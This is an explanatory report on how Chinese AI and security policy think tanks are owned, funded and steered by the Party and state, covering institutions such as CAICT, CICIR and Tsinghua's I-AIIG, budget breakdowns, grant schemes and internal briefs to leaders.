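# State Funding and Party Direction of Chinese AI and Security Policy Think Tanks

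## Which Chinese institutions write about AI and security, and whom they belong to

Most of the Chinese institutions that publish on artificial intelligence (AI) policy and national security belong to a ministry, a state academy or a public university, and the Chinese Communist Party supervises all of them. They write reports for officials, help draft rules and technical standards, and meet foreign experts. Governments and researchers abroad read their published work for clues to how China's leaders see the dangers of advanced AI and the competition with the United States. How much these readers can learn from a text depends partly on what kind of institution produced it and whom that institution answers to.

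### What counts as a think tank

The Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, defined think tanks in guidelines they issued in 2015. *Chinese Think Tanks in the Xi Jinping Era* (Jargad, 2025) translates the definition as a "non-profit research and consulting institution" that works on strategic issues and public policy to serve the decision-making of the Party and government. Unlike the English term, this definition does not imply that a think tank is outside government. Think tanks should also develop theory, guide public opinion, provide social services and conduct public diplomacy, so their official job includes explaining government policy to the public at home and abroad.

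A Chinese directory for 2022 lists 1,928 active think tanks. *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, an analysis by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, uses the same figure. Jargad compares it with the 429 that a University of Pennsylvania index counted in 2012. Different people compiled the two lists, so some of the growth may come from different definitions of a think tank. A former head of one of the government's main research centres put the total at about 2,000, with the party-state (the Party and the government together) running 90 percent of them. Li (2022), in *A Ladder to Power and Influence*, repeats that estimate and breaks it down into about 40 at national level, 160 under the provinces and 1,300 under cities and prefectures. Those add up to 1,500, well short of the 1,800 that 90 percent would imply, so the numbers are rough. On any of these counts, most Chinese think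 tanks are small local offices that have nothing to do with AI.

### The public institution

The most important legal category here is the public institution (shiye danwei, 事业单位). The state founds public institutions to provide services such as research, teaching or medical care, but they are not government departments. They register as legal entities under rules from 1998. Each has a supervising body, which is the ministry, academy, university or other organisation formally responsible for it. Jargad notes that the supervising body does much to shape a think tank's agenda and influence, and that its rank in the administrative hierarchy determines the think tank's.

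The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID, or 赛迪研究院 for short in Chinese) describes itself as a public institution directly under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), here called the industry ministry. The description comes from a notice recruiting postdoctoral researchers, 赛迪研究院's *中国电子信息产业发展研究院2025年博士后研究人员招聘公告* (2025). CCID has more than 2,600 staff and controls 20 companies, and it says its customers have included over 400 local governments and 5,000 businesses. Foreigners can find such a body hard to classify. UNIDO's *China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)*, a participant profile for a United Nations industry forum in December 2024, lists it under "Authority/Government", but the profile's text calls it a public institution.

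### Access and freedom

MERICS sorts Chinese think tanks into three types by how close they are to the party-state. Those closer to it generally have better access to decision-makers but less freedom.

Official think tanks are units inside Party or government organisations, led by Party secretaries with a formal bureaucratic rank. They have the most direct influence on policy. The Development Research Center (DRC), for instance, reports straight to the State Council, helps draft development plans and has access to data that few others can get. However, official think tanks also have the most controlled research environment. MERICS adds that a good deal of critical discussion may go on inside them, but only for an elite audience, so it would not be visible in their publications.

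Semi-official think tanks belong to a public organisation such as a university or an industry association. They have more choice of topic, subject to the parent organisation's oversight. The Chongyang Institute at Renmin University in Beijing was set up with a grant from a private fund manager, but the university's Party committee supervises it and can veto its activities or start disciplinary proceedings. MERICS thinks the committee probably has little effect on daily management or research topics. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) are also semi-official, although CASS has more access to leaders than the term suggests. Li cites a former CASS vice-president as saying that it can send reports directly to roughly 40 of the country's highest leaders.

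Civil think tanks do not belong to a public body. They register with the Ministry of Civil Affairs, raise their own money, and have the least direct influence on policy and often poor access to data. Each must have a government unit or a social science federation as a sponsor to supervise it, and a think tank that loses its sponsor can lose its registration. Some may be closer to the Party than they appear. The Center for China and Globalization in Beijing calls itself independent, but MERICS points to possible links with the United Front Work Department, the Party organ that cultivates groups outside the Party. The Center responded with a statement that stressed its non-governmental character.

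Other scholars classify these institutions differently. The think tank researcher Zhu Xufeng, whose scheme Jargad summarises, would exclude research offices inside government agencies because they cannot decide what to study or when. Zhu counts the DRC as semi-official, since it is a separate public institution, and university institutes as civil. MERICS calls the DRC official and university institutes semi-official. The same Tsinghua University centre can therefore be "civil" in one account and "semi-official" in another with no change in its position, so it is worth checking which body supervises a centre before relying on the label.

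### From government research offices to Xi Jinping

Before the 1980s, China had few research institutes of this kind. Jargad describes them as copies of a Soviet model, closely controlled by the state bureaucracies they served. They had limited influence on China's top leaders. According to Li, Mao Zedong made the major decisions largely alone, and Deng Xiaoping hardly consulted think tanks, although he improved the standing of intellectuals.

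Modern think tanks began as government research offices during the economic reforms of the 1980s. The State Council created the DRC in 1985 by merging several research centres. From the mid-1990s, as the authorities gradually relaxed the rules on private and commercial organisations, universities opened hundreds of research centres, ministries added institutes, and private donors and companies entered the field. Five economics professors had already founded the Unirule Institute of Economics, one of the best-known independent bodies, in 1993 to argue for market reform. Leaders also began listening to scholars more. Jiang Zemin often took advice from scholars in Shanghai, and think tanks there supplied analysis for China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Under Hu Jintao, scholars at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, helped to develop the doctrine of China's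 "peaceful rise".

In 2013 Xi Jinping, the Party's new leader, began to call for "think tanks with Chinese characteristics" and made loyalty to the Party a basic principle for them. MERICS dates the narrowing of debate from the same year, and the think tank Unirule had to close in 2019. Li accepts much of the criticism of this turn but argues that it can obscure how Xi also made think tanks a national strategy and promoted scholars to high office, because governing a complex economy takes expertise. The institutes gained status and demand for their advice but lost room to criticise policy in public.

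### Who makes AI policy

After the US and Chinese leaders met in May 2026 and agreed to open a government dialogue on AI, Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* mapped the Chinese bureaucracy that deals with AI. The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), led the drafting of China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content, and set up the system for registering and testing models before release. Its main concern was long politically unwelcome content, but over the past two years or so it has also turned to other dangers, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks.

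The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across ministries. The leadership apparently gave it that role after ChatGPT appeared but never announced the decision, and Sheehan could not establish how the coordination works. The industry ministry handles AI in industry, co-signs the CAC's regulations and does much of the technical work for them. The Ministry of Science and Technology advises on long-term strategy and funds major projects, while the Ministry of Foreign Affairs leads AI diplomacy. The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, helps test for cyber vulnerabilities.

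The State Council, which issues the big development plans, and a set of Party commissions sit above these agencies. The state and Party hierarchies overlap. The CAC doubles as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, whose chair is Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, and since 2023 the science ministry has housed the office of the Central Science and Technology Commission. According to Sheehan, the Party holds the real political power and exercises it through reporting lines to these commissions and through Party committees inside state organisations. Sheehan admits that some of this is informed guesswork, especially about rivalries between agencies.

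### The main institutions

The table shows whom the most important bodies for AI and security belong to. None belongs to the CAC or, formally, to the NDRC, so the best-known Chinese writers on AI mostly work outside the lead regulator. The separation is not complete, because experts from the industry ministry's institute, CAICT, have sat on key working groups of TC260, the standards committee that now works under the CAC on AI safety, as DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, noted in 2018.

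| Institution | Supervising body | Legal form | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Industry ministry | Public institution | Telecoms and digital policy, standards, AI testing |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Industry ministry | Public institution | Industrial policy, software testing, consulting |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) | State Council | Public institution | Natural science and technology, including AI |
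| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) | State Council | Public institution | Economics, society, international affairs |
| Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) | Tsinghua University | Institute within a public university | Global AI governance |
| Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) | Tsinghua University | Centre within a public university | Security and foreign policy |
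| China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) | Ministry of State Security | State research institute; a bureau of the ministry in US accounts | International affairs, above all the United States |
| China Institute of International Studies (CIIS) | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | State research institute | Foreign policy |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed; supervising body unclear | Unclear | AI research and model evaluation |
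| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) | Beijing's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology | "New-type research and development institution" | AI safety and governance |
| Concordia AI | None known | Private; calls itself a social enterprise | AI safety, including frontier AI risk |

CAICT belongs to the industry ministry. The institute's catalogue of services, 中国信通院's *产品服务导册* (2021), gives its legal form as a research public institution directly under the ministry. A Chinese submission to the United Nations telecommunications agency, as summarized in ITU (2025), also places it under the ministry, as did Sheehan in 2026.

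Tsinghua University approved I-AIIG in April 2020, partly to provide intellectual support for China's role in global AI governance. Xue Lan, a science policy scholar, still headed it in summer 2026, according to the newsletter Pekingnology. Tsinghua's security centre, CISS, dates from November 2018 and says in its mission statement that it "serves China's foreign policy and national security endeavors". According to CISS's published staff list, the university's deputy Party secretary heads the management committee, and one of the centre's deputy directors, Xiao Qian, is also vice dean of I-AIIG.

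CICIR's affiliation is harder to establish because Chinese media rarely mention it. Interpret: China, a translation project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, calls the institute a bureau of the Ministry of State Security in notes from 2026. Better evidence comes from a magazine of the official Xinhua news agency, which described CICIR in 2009 as "subordinate" to the ministry. Open Source Center's *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011), produced by a US government unit that monitored foreign media, reports that description. It also cites Hong Kong press reports that Geng Huichang, then the minister, had been CICIR's president in the early 1990s. CIIS has existed since 1956, and the foreign ministry directly administers it, as both MERICS and Lingua Sinica's *China Institute of International Studies* record.

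The newer AI bodies fit the old categories less well. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 survey of Chinese organisations that do similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, describes the Shanghai AI Laboratory only as "government-backed". The "new-type" label for Beijing-AISI comes from its partner, the Liu Chao Lab at Beijing Normal University, which also names the city bureau that supervises the institute. Beijing-AISI's founding dean, Zeng Yi, is also a CAS professor, according to a conference biography, SCAI's *Yi ZENG* (2025). Concordia AI is the only body in the table with no known state owner. MERICS does not include "social enterprise" among the common legal statuses it lists for civil think tanks, so the term does not show who, if anyone, must approve Concordia's work. Concordia does cooperate with the state. In March 2024 it and CAICT jointly invited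 submissions on good practice in managing frontier AI risk, the danger of severe harm from the most capable general-purpose systems.

Several of these institutions also appear abroad under a shared name, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted around the Paris AI summit of February 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* lists eight members, among them CAICT, CCID, Tsinghua, the Shanghai laboratory and the CAS Institute of Automation, but not Beijing-AISI, despite its name. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) point out in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that the association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and they judged its exact relationship to the government unclear. Sheehan has since heard that it sits under the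 NDRC, although it is not formally part of the government.

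## Where the money comes from

A public institution can draw on the state budget, sell services, take commissions from ministries, compete for research grants and accept donations. Many do several of these at once, so ownership alone does not show who pays for an institute's work. Most of these channels carry state money, but it can appear in an institute's accounts as earned income, which makes the accounts easy to misread.

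### Appropriation and operating income

Fiscal appropriation is money that a public institution receives directly from the state budget. Central institutes get theirs through the budget of the ministry or academy above them. They must spend it on the purposes listed in that budget, even if they carry it over into a later year. They must also report their results against performance targets.

Operating income (shiye shouru, 事业收入) is money an institute earns from professional work such as research, consulting or testing. The customer may be a ministry, a local government or a company, and what the institute owes the customer depends on the contract.

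The 2015 Party and government guidelines, translated in DigiChina's *CCP General Office and State Council General Office Opinions* (2015), called for think tanks' budgets and funding to be open. Several central institutes now publish annual budgets online.

### One budget in full

The China Academy of Industrial Internet was founded in 2018 and, like CAICT and CCID, belongs directly to the industry ministry. It studies policy and standards for connecting factory equipment and data, and builds and runs some of the state's systems in that field. 中国工业互联网研究院's *2026年度部门预算* (2026) lists the academy's budget for the year as 805.19 million yuan, or roughly $117 million.

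| Source | Million yuan | Share of total | Share of new income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income | 545.01 | 67.69% | 90.1% |
| Carried over from earlier years | 129.51 | 16.08% | – |
| Drawn from reserves | 70.91 | 8.81% | – |
| New fiscal appropriation | 35.75 | 4.44% | 5.9% |
| Other income, such as interest | 23.00 | 2.86% | 3.8% |
| Payments from subordinate units | 1.00 | 0.12% | 0.2% |

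Excluding carried-over money and reserves, which date from earlier years, the academy has 604.77 million yuan of new income. About 90 percent of this is operating income and about 6 percent is appropriation. The appropriation covers only 19.80 million of the 359.02 million yuan in staff and running costs. It is 23.5 percent lower than in 2025, which the academy attributes partly to the central leadership's austerity drive.

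The academy's budget does not show how much of its 545 million yuan in operating income comes from government and how much from companies, so it does not support the conclusion that the academy is commercially funded and free to say what it likes. The budget defines operating income only as earnings from professional and related activities, and names no customers. Ministries may well be among the largest, since the academy's official duties include running the national industrial internet data centre and supporting government regulation. It also offers consulting, product development, training and exhibitions, which companies presumably buy.

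Even if all of the money came from companies, the ministry would still own the academy. Company money would also create pressure to keep customers happy, as CAICT's testing business does.

One research project in the budget, worth 7.78 million yuan and almost entirely state-funded, is an example of what the academy must deliver in return for state funding. The targets include more than three research reports, more than three expert reviews and a satisfaction rate of at least 80 percent among users. They do not specify what the research should conclude.

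### The same money under two names

Other institutes have a very different mix of funding. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (中国工程院), an advisory body directly under the State Council, gets most of its money as appropriation, according to its *2026年部门预算* (2026). Its strategy centre (中国工程院战略咨询中心), which has a separate budget, gets no appropriation, according to the centre's *2026年度预算* (2026). The Institute of Computing Technology (中国科学院计算技术研究所), part of CAS, falls in between, according to its *2026年预算*. The shares below are of new income, calculated as above.

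| Institution | New income (million yuan) | Appropriation | Operating income | Other | Carried over or from reserves (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Industrial Internet | 604.8 | 5.9% | 90.1% | 4.0% | 200.4 |
| Chinese Academy of Engineering, including its strategy centre | 654.7 | 89.1% | 10.6% | 0.3% | 250.6 |
| The strategy centre alone | 61.8 | 0% | 97.6% | 2.4% | 59.9 |
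| CAS Institute of Computing Technology | 1,243.1 | 54.1% | 44.2% | 1.6% | 1,445.0 |

The engineering academy both receives and provides funding. It sets up more than 200 advisory projects a year, and its 2026 budget allocates 483.19 million yuan of appropriated money to work it commissions from other bodies. Its strategy centre, which Chinese administrators class as self-funded, earns nearly all its income from consulting research and related services. The centre's first listed duty is to support the academy's advisory projects.

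The academy is therefore probably one of the centre's main customers, though this is an inference, because neither budget lists the payers. If so, the same money is counted as an appropriation when the academy receives it and as operating income when the centre does. The centre officially earns 98 percent of its income, but much of that could still be state budget money received through the academy.

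The computing institute is a laboratory for processors and computing systems, not a policy institute, so it serves here only as a comparison. It plans to spend 40 million yuan this year under the heading of the natural science fund, a state grant programme, but its list of spending from the year's appropriation omits that heading. State grants may therefore reach it as operating income, although carried-over money could also explain the omission.

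These figures cannot be applied to CAICT or CCID. A search found no 2026 budget for CAICT, but that is only weak evidence that it has not published one. The industrial internet academy's 90 percent share is not a reliable guide to CAICT's, because the two do different business. CCID counts its government and business customers, but the count does not show how much each group pays.

The four budgets are an even poorer guide to institutes linked to the security services. They cover civilian technical bodies, and even these do not disclose their customers, the price of individual contracts or the questions they were paid to answer. CICIR belongs to the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service with obvious reasons to disclose even less about the research it pays for. The budgets are therefore no basis for assuming any particular split between appropriation and commissions in CICIR's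 funding.

### Commissions from government

A commission gives the customer the most direct say over research, because the customer chooses the question. Under the 2015 guidelines, central Party and state policy offices are to publish what they need to know and steer think tanks towards it through tenders, government purchasing, direct commissions and joint projects. The guidelines let departments buy consulting reports, draft plans and survey data, either by open tender or from a single supplier without competition.

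Some requests come through written instructions (pishi, 批示), which are comments that leaders write on reports and that can order action or further research. According to MERICS, officials use this channel to ask think tanks for particular studies, and sometimes provide funding. A study might cover urban transport or provide background for a meeting with foreign visitors.

In return, the institute must give the customer a report, and it loses control over publication. The DigiChina translation includes a rule that findings on topics commissioned by Party committees and governments "may not be openly published without permission". Outsiders may therefore never see an institute's best-funded work on AI. What it does publish could be a side product or a version the customer agreed to release.

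A ministry can commission research without dictating the conclusions, and one that wants to avoid mistakes has reasons to pay for honest answers. The guidelines also ask departments to compare different think tanks' assessments before major decisions, though it is unclear how often they do so. A small institute that depends on one ministry for repeat business will find it hard to deliver findings that the ministry doesn't want.

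### State research grants

Scholars at universities and academies can also compete for state grants, which leave them more choice. The most important source for policy research is the National Social Science Fund. The office that runs it answers to a leading group that the Party's propaganda chief chaired in 2020, according to *More Money for Marxism in China’s Social Science Research*, an analysis of the Fund's grants from 1993 to 2020 by MacroPolo, a research group that has since closed. The office's spending on grants rose from 1.8 billion yuan in 2015 to 2.6 billion in 2019, and the average grant was about 470,000 yuan.

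MacroPolo found that under Xi the share of projects on Marxism, ethnic studies and Party history grew fastest, while the share on economics, law, literature and philosophy fell most. Projects with Xi's name or his signature ideology in the title peaked at about 8 percent of all grants in 2018 and fell to 3.2 percent in 2020. These figures are old and cover topics rather than findings, but they show that the Party can shift what scholars study by moving money between subjects, without rejecting anyone's conclusions.

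The Fund's list of priorities for this year, 国家社会科学基金 (2026), includes the development and governance of AI, the ethics of science and technology, and the effects of digital technology on jobs and society. These headings are broad and leave applicants a good deal of freedom. Sun Yat-sen University (中山大学)'s guide for its staff, *2026年国家社会科学基金年度项目新变化解析及常见问题释疑* (2026), says that the Fund no longer sets topics for each discipline, and that applicants should word their own rather than copy a heading from the list. NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Social Science Grants* (2026) also says that applicants can propose their own topics.

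The freedom has political limits. The call for applications, which the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (上海财经大学) passed on to its scholars, requires the "correct political direction" and states that the Fund should serve the work of the Party and the state. The Fund's rules on project money make the project leader legally liable for how the grant is spent and the university responsible for supervising it day to day.

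Beijing's city fund gives applicants less choice of topic. Its guide for 2026, 北京市社会科学基金 (2026), has three themes. Two are China's "independent knowledge system" in the social sciences and Beijing's part in modernisation, and applicants under these must use the city's exact titles. Only the third, on basic and frontier questions, lets scholars choose their own subject, and the city caps the number of applications from each institution. A "competitive grant" can therefore fund anything from a scholar's own idea to research that the government specifies and several applicants compete to do.

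The National Natural Science Foundation of China funds basic science, including much of the technical work on AI. Its money comes from the central budget and must follow state science plans, according to its 2022 budget (National Natural Science Foundation of China, 2022). It now works under the leadership of the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body, according to its notice to applicants, *关于2026年度国家自然科学基金项目申请与结题等有关事项的通告* (国家自然科学基金委员会, 2026).

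One of its programmes, a major research plan on explainable and general AI methods, is directly relevant to AI safety. According to the plan's project guide, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026), the plan aims to make deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, less fragile, easier to explain and less dependent on large amounts of data. It also aims to support China's leading position in international technological competition. A scientist with this funding might do work that makes AI systems safer, but would have described it in the application as a way to win that competition. The competitive language in such a document is therefore weak evidence of what the scientists themselves think about risk.

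The Foundation also funds research on policy questions. In June 2026, its management sciences department opened a call for research on how AI affects the economy and society and how policy should respond. NYU Shanghai passed the call on to local scholars in *2026 NSFC Department of Management Sciences Emergency Management Project Phase II* (2026). The department chose the subject and filed the call under "emergency management" projects.

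These grants favour established institutions. Applicants normally need to work for a host institution that the Foundation recognises. The Foundation's 2026 application rules let a researcher in China who doesn't work for a host institution apply with one's consent, but only for two types of grant. A private AI safety group would probably need a university or state institute as a partner to get a larger grant.

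Universities can also draw on a central fund for social science, the "prosperity plan". Under the plan's funding rules, the Ministry of Finance approves the budget, the Ministry of Education runs the programme and each university is responsible for its own spending. The plan pays for both research and compulsory courses in political thought, and one of its aims is to build academic disciplines with "Chinese characteristics".

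In *China's Research Funding for the Humanities and Social Sciences*, Yang and Lin (2025) distinguish between "vertical" money, which comes from government programmes, and "horizontal" money, which comes from companies and other clients. They argue that personal connections, rigid performance targets and an unequal distribution of resources make the system less fair and less inventive, and that the social sciences lag behind natural science and engineering because policy favours the latter. China's central government budgeted 426.42 billion yuan for science and technology in 2026 (Chen, 2026, *China's Science Spending to Top USD58 Billion for First Time This Year*), which is more than a hundred times what the National Social Science Fund's office spent on grants in 2019.

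### Money for status, and payment by results

Since 2015 the central leadership has given selected advisory institutes the title of national high-end think tank, which brings money from a special central fund. The fund's 2015 rules are harder to find than the documents that cite them, but a similar scheme in Beijing shows how such funding can work.

The Beijing city government pays its "capital high-end think tanks" an annual sum through a municipal think tank council. In 2018, the Capital University of Economics and Business adopted rules for its share. The university's think tank draws up a budget, the university reviews it, and the city's federation of social science associations approves it. A single project can normally cost up to 300,000 yuan. If the work fails its review or the think tank loses its title, the university has 30 days to return both the unspent money and what the city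 has already paid out. The city's Party publicity department, the finance bureau and the federation can inspect the accounts.

The scheme also pays bonuses. Researchers qualify if central or city leaders adopt or "value and affirm" their findings. They can also qualify by taking part in think tank dialogues abroad and publishing in major foreign media to wide effect. The city can therefore reward a Chinese expert for appearing at a foreign conference. Peking University's 2018 rules for the same city money cap bonuses at 30 percent of the year's grant. Researchers whose projects fail must repay the money, go on a blacklist and cannot apply the following year.

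The Central Institute of Socialism, which runs a think tank on the Party's work with non-Party groups, offers research grants of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan and ties the amount to results. Under its project rules, a researcher who wants to keep the full 200,000 must publish an article in a top national publication, publish a book with an influential publisher, or write an internal brief (neican, 内参, a report for officials only) that receives a favourable written instruction from a central leader. For 100,000 yuan, an instruction from a leader of provincial or ministerial rank is enough. The institute pays 60 percent at the start and the rest according to the result, and takes money back if the result falls short.

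Shenzhen's Qianhai zone has a similar payment schedule, meant to attract think tanks. The Qianhai Authority offers each think tank up to 6 million yuan a year in principle. It pays a one-time 1 million yuan for national high-end status and 1,000 to 10,000 yuan for a report that a higher-level department adopts. It also pays 8,000 yuan for a signed article in official state media, if the article's main examples come from Qianhai's development.

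None of these schemes is specifically about AI, and the amounts are small next to the budgets above. But they reward a researcher more for a finding that a leader likes or can act on than for one that is merely correct, and they give little financial reason to tell a leader that a favoured policy is failing. This does not necessarily lead researchers to play down AI risk. If leaders are worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks, a well-argued warning about them might earn a favourable instruction. A warning that called for slowing down an industry the leaders want to expand would be less likely to earn one. Researchers at the Central Institute of Socialism can also satisfy the rules with a journal article, so the incentive to please leaders is not overwhelming.

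### Companies and donors

The 2015 guidelines encourage companies, social organisations and individuals to donate to think tanks. Company money can also be combined with state money, as in the joint funds that the Natural Science Foundation runs with companies. 国家自然科学基金委员会's *关于发布2026年度国家自然科学基金企业创新发展联合基金项目指南（第二批）的通告* (2026), a call for proposals for one of these funds, lists research topics under the name of the company concerned. The first company listed is China National Petroleum Corporation, itself state-owned, with a project on plastics. A large project in this fund receives about 10 million yuan over four years. The grant formally comes from a state foundation, but the company has evidently helped to choose the research topic.

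The Chongyang Institute at Renmin University is the best-known example of private funding at a public university. The Shanghai Chongyang Investment Group provided its founding grant in 2013, and MERICS describes the institute as largely privately funded, although the university supplies some of the staff. The university's Party committee keeps its veto regardless of who funds the institute.

Private funding has not made the institute a critic of the government, and a donor with a business in China would have little to gain from paying for dissent. The institute's executive dean, Wang Wen, wrote a column for the nationalist newspaper *Global Times* until 2022, has advised several ministries and has briefed Xi. MERICS places the institute among the think tanks that mainly promote official views at home, and notes that its focus has recently moved from development and infrastructure towards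 global governance and US-China relations. It is hard to tell how much the Party committee shapes these positions. MERICS does not expect the committee to interfere much, and Wang may simply hold these views.

The Center for China and Globalization, founded in 2008, does not belong to a university or ministry. It says on its website that it is "not an organ of the Communist Party of China (CCP) and the Chinese ..." and that it relies on donations and grants from Chinese private companies and multinationals.

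MERICS's doubts about this independence are based more on the Center's personnel than on its funding. The Center's founder, Wang Huiyao, served as a counsellor to the State Council and, until 2021, sat on the council of the Western Returned Scholars Association, a body for Chinese who have studied abroad. The association works under the guidance of the United Front Work Department. MERICS concedes that this is "not a direct confirmation" of a link between the Center and the department, but thinks the Center is probably closer to the party-state than it admits.

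The Center replied that it is non-governmental and that its purpose is to improve communication between China and the rest of the world. Both accounts can be true, because a think tank can live entirely on donations while its founder has close ties to the Party. A list of donors would show only how the Center is funded. The Center also needs official goodwill, since its work involves bringing foreign and Chinese officials together. MERICS sees this as useful to Beijing, which can try out ideas on foreigners through the Center without committing itself. The Center may still be a more flexible partner for foreign visitors than a ministry.

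### Foreign money

Multinationals are the clearest foreign source of funding in these accounts, but the only evidence is a mention by the Center for China and Globalization, which doesn't make clear which companies give or how much. The passage on donations in the 2015 guidelines does not mention foreign donors, though the guidelines encourage joint research with institutes abroad as long as China keeps the lead. The State Council's Development Research Center has worked with the World Bank for years, so foreign partners are acceptable even close to the top of government.

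China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations, as passed in 2016, bars Chinese institutions from taking money from a foreign group unless that group has registered an office in China or filed its activity with the police. A foreign foundation that wanted to fund Chinese research on AI risk would therefore usually need official consent first, and the Chinese recipient would have to answer to the authorities as well as to the donor.

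## How the Party controls posts, topics and publication

The Party can direct a think tank even without funding it, by influencing who runs it, which questions reach it and what it may publish. Most of the current rules go back to guidelines that the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued in January 2015.

### The 2015 guidelines

The guidelines are an "opinion", a type of policy document that, as Jargad explains, is not binding like a law but has strong political authority. Ministries and local governments base their own detailed rules on it.

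Clause 5 lists "Party management of think tanks" (DigiChina's translation) as its first principle. Clause 24 applies this to daily work by requiring each supervising body to guarantee that everything its think tanks do conforms to the Party's line and policies. Central policy offices steer topics through tenders and commissions, which are based on clause 12.

Clause 16 bars think tanks from publishing commissioned work without permission, as well as anything that involves national security or scientific, technological or commercial secrets. The guidelines do not define these terms. Much AI research could fall under one of them, so think tanks may need permission to publish much more than commissioned reports.

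Clause 22 contains a slogan that local rules have since repeated: research has no forbidden zones, but propaganda has discipline. In principle, scholars may study anything as long as they follow the Party's line when they address the public. The Chinese word for propaganda, *xuanchuan*, also means publicity, so this discipline can cover a newspaper column or a conference speech.

Clause 5 of the same document encourages "equal discussion between different academic viewpoints and different policy recommendations". This is compatible with the limits on publication if the disagreement stays inside the system. Jargad sees the whole policy as an attempt to get expert advice while keeping political control, and to have more Chinese voices abroad while keeping their messages consistent.

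### Who runs the institutes

The Party controls official think tanks most directly, because it appoints their leaders and can move them between institutes and government offices like other officials. MERICS gives the example of Yin Hejun, who went from deputy Party secretary of CAS to minister of science and technology. Bi Jingquan moved the other way, retiring as Party secretary of the national market regulator to lead the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a think tank in Beijing. Wang Qishan, once a rural economist at CASS, rose to be China's vice-president.

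This movement gives institutes leaders who know how officials make decisions. It also gives directors who hope to become ministers good reason not to embarrass the people who decide on promotions. In other countries, retired officials also join think tanks, and MERICS gives Brookings in Washington as an example. But Chinese institutes share a ranking system with the government, which makes them more clearly part of it. The 2015 guidelines encourage more exchange, including part-time government posts for think tank experts.

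Rank may affect ordinary researchers as well. The South China Morning Post opinion column *China’s think tanks overflow, but most still think what they’re told to* argues that researchers with bureaucratic ranks try to guess what leaders want and draw their conclusions accordingly. This is one columnist's judgement, and there are counterexamples. In the more liberal period under Hu Jintao, Ge Yanfeng of the DRC publicly called the national health care reform unsuccessful but later still took part in the Politburo's study sessions.

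At universities, the parent institution's Party committee holds a final veto, as at Renmin University. The veto can have an effect even if the committee never uses it, because a director will probably not propose an event the committee would cancel.

Party involvement seems to vary between universities. In *Strengthening CPC's Comprehensive Leadership over the Construction of New Think Tanks in Universities*, He and Wang (2024), two members of staff at Peking University, recommended that university Party committees take unified charge of their think tanks and set up a special office to coordinate them. They also wanted the Party to have a stronger political role in recruitment. These recommendations suggest that not every university already had such arrangements.

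Recent rules give the Party a formal role at other kinds of institution. The Chinese Academy of Engineering's 2025 rules for advisory projects let the academy's Party group, its internal leadership body, decide the most important regulations and the annual funding plan. Specialist committees manage the individual projects. An industry association issued a standard for state-owned companies on building think tanks, which took effect in January 2025. Its first chapter after the definitions covers Party-building, which means organising Party members and political education inside an institution.

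### National high-end think tanks

Some institutes hold the title of national high-end think tank, which ties them more closely to the leadership. The 2015 guidelines planned for 50 to 100 such institutes. A central leading group approved a pilot programme in November 2015, and it began with a conference in Beijing on 1 December, according to China's official social science news site.

By 2021 the programme had 29 members. Jargad counts nine large institutions directly under the Central Committee, the State Council or the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. He lists 17 more under universities and research institutions, one under a state-owned company, and two as non-governmental. MERICS, however, describes all 29 as official think tanks, public universities or their institutes. The two sources probably classify a couple of borderline bodies differently.

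The Central Publicity Department, which manages the Party's messages at home and abroad, is in charge of the programme. Jargad finds this choice revealing because the leadership could have chosen the Central Policy Research Office, which works on policy. A council of ministry officials and think tank representatives sets the criteria and evaluates the members. The office that runs the National Social Science Fund handles the daily work.

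Members get extra money and a direct channel to the Party's Central General Office, which selects and circulates reports for the top leaders. In return, members must take on research tasks that the party-state assigns. Jargad adds that they can freely choose their other topics.

Ma (2018), writing for the DRC, listed five requirements for these institutes, and the first was to keep to the correct political orientation. But Ma also wanted researchers to visit poor areas and places where "risks and contradictions are concentrated", and complained that some think tanks valued the quantity of research over its quality. The leadership evidently wants to hear about problems, at least in places where local officials might hide them.

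### From request to internal brief

Think tanks give much of their advice in unpublished internal briefs. The East is Read's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases*, which introduces an account by the political scientist Wang Shaoguang, explains that briefs are appealing because they can go straight to a decision-maker without passing through each level of the bureaucracy.

*Dig Deep and Reach Wide* (Zhao, 2022) gives the most detailed account of the system. It draws on interviews with six officials, nine scholars and three university administrators in China. Zhao found them through personal contacts and those contacts' recommendations, so the interviews are better evidence of how the system works than of how common each practice is.

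A brief often begins with a request. Local Party office staff look for leading researchers in a field, arrange a meeting and try to build a lasting relationship. Requests also come from ministries, high-level leaders and the Xinhua news agency, which gathers confidential reports as well as public news. One scholar had received requests from the provincial government, the city government and Xinhua, and preferred Xinhua because it had asked first.

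The author then writes a brief of up to about 6,000 words on what the problem is, what to do about it and who should act. It does not need the review of earlier research and detailed evidence that an academic article would. The local Party office edits the text and may send it on to the Central General Office, which processes such reports daily. Melbourne Asia Review's *Does academic opinion matter* describes how the office then selects and combines reports into classified journals for senior leaders. Jargad lists several grades of these journals. The most restricted go to Politburo members, others to ministers and provincial chiefs, and a weekly selection reaches county leaders and army officers at regiment level.

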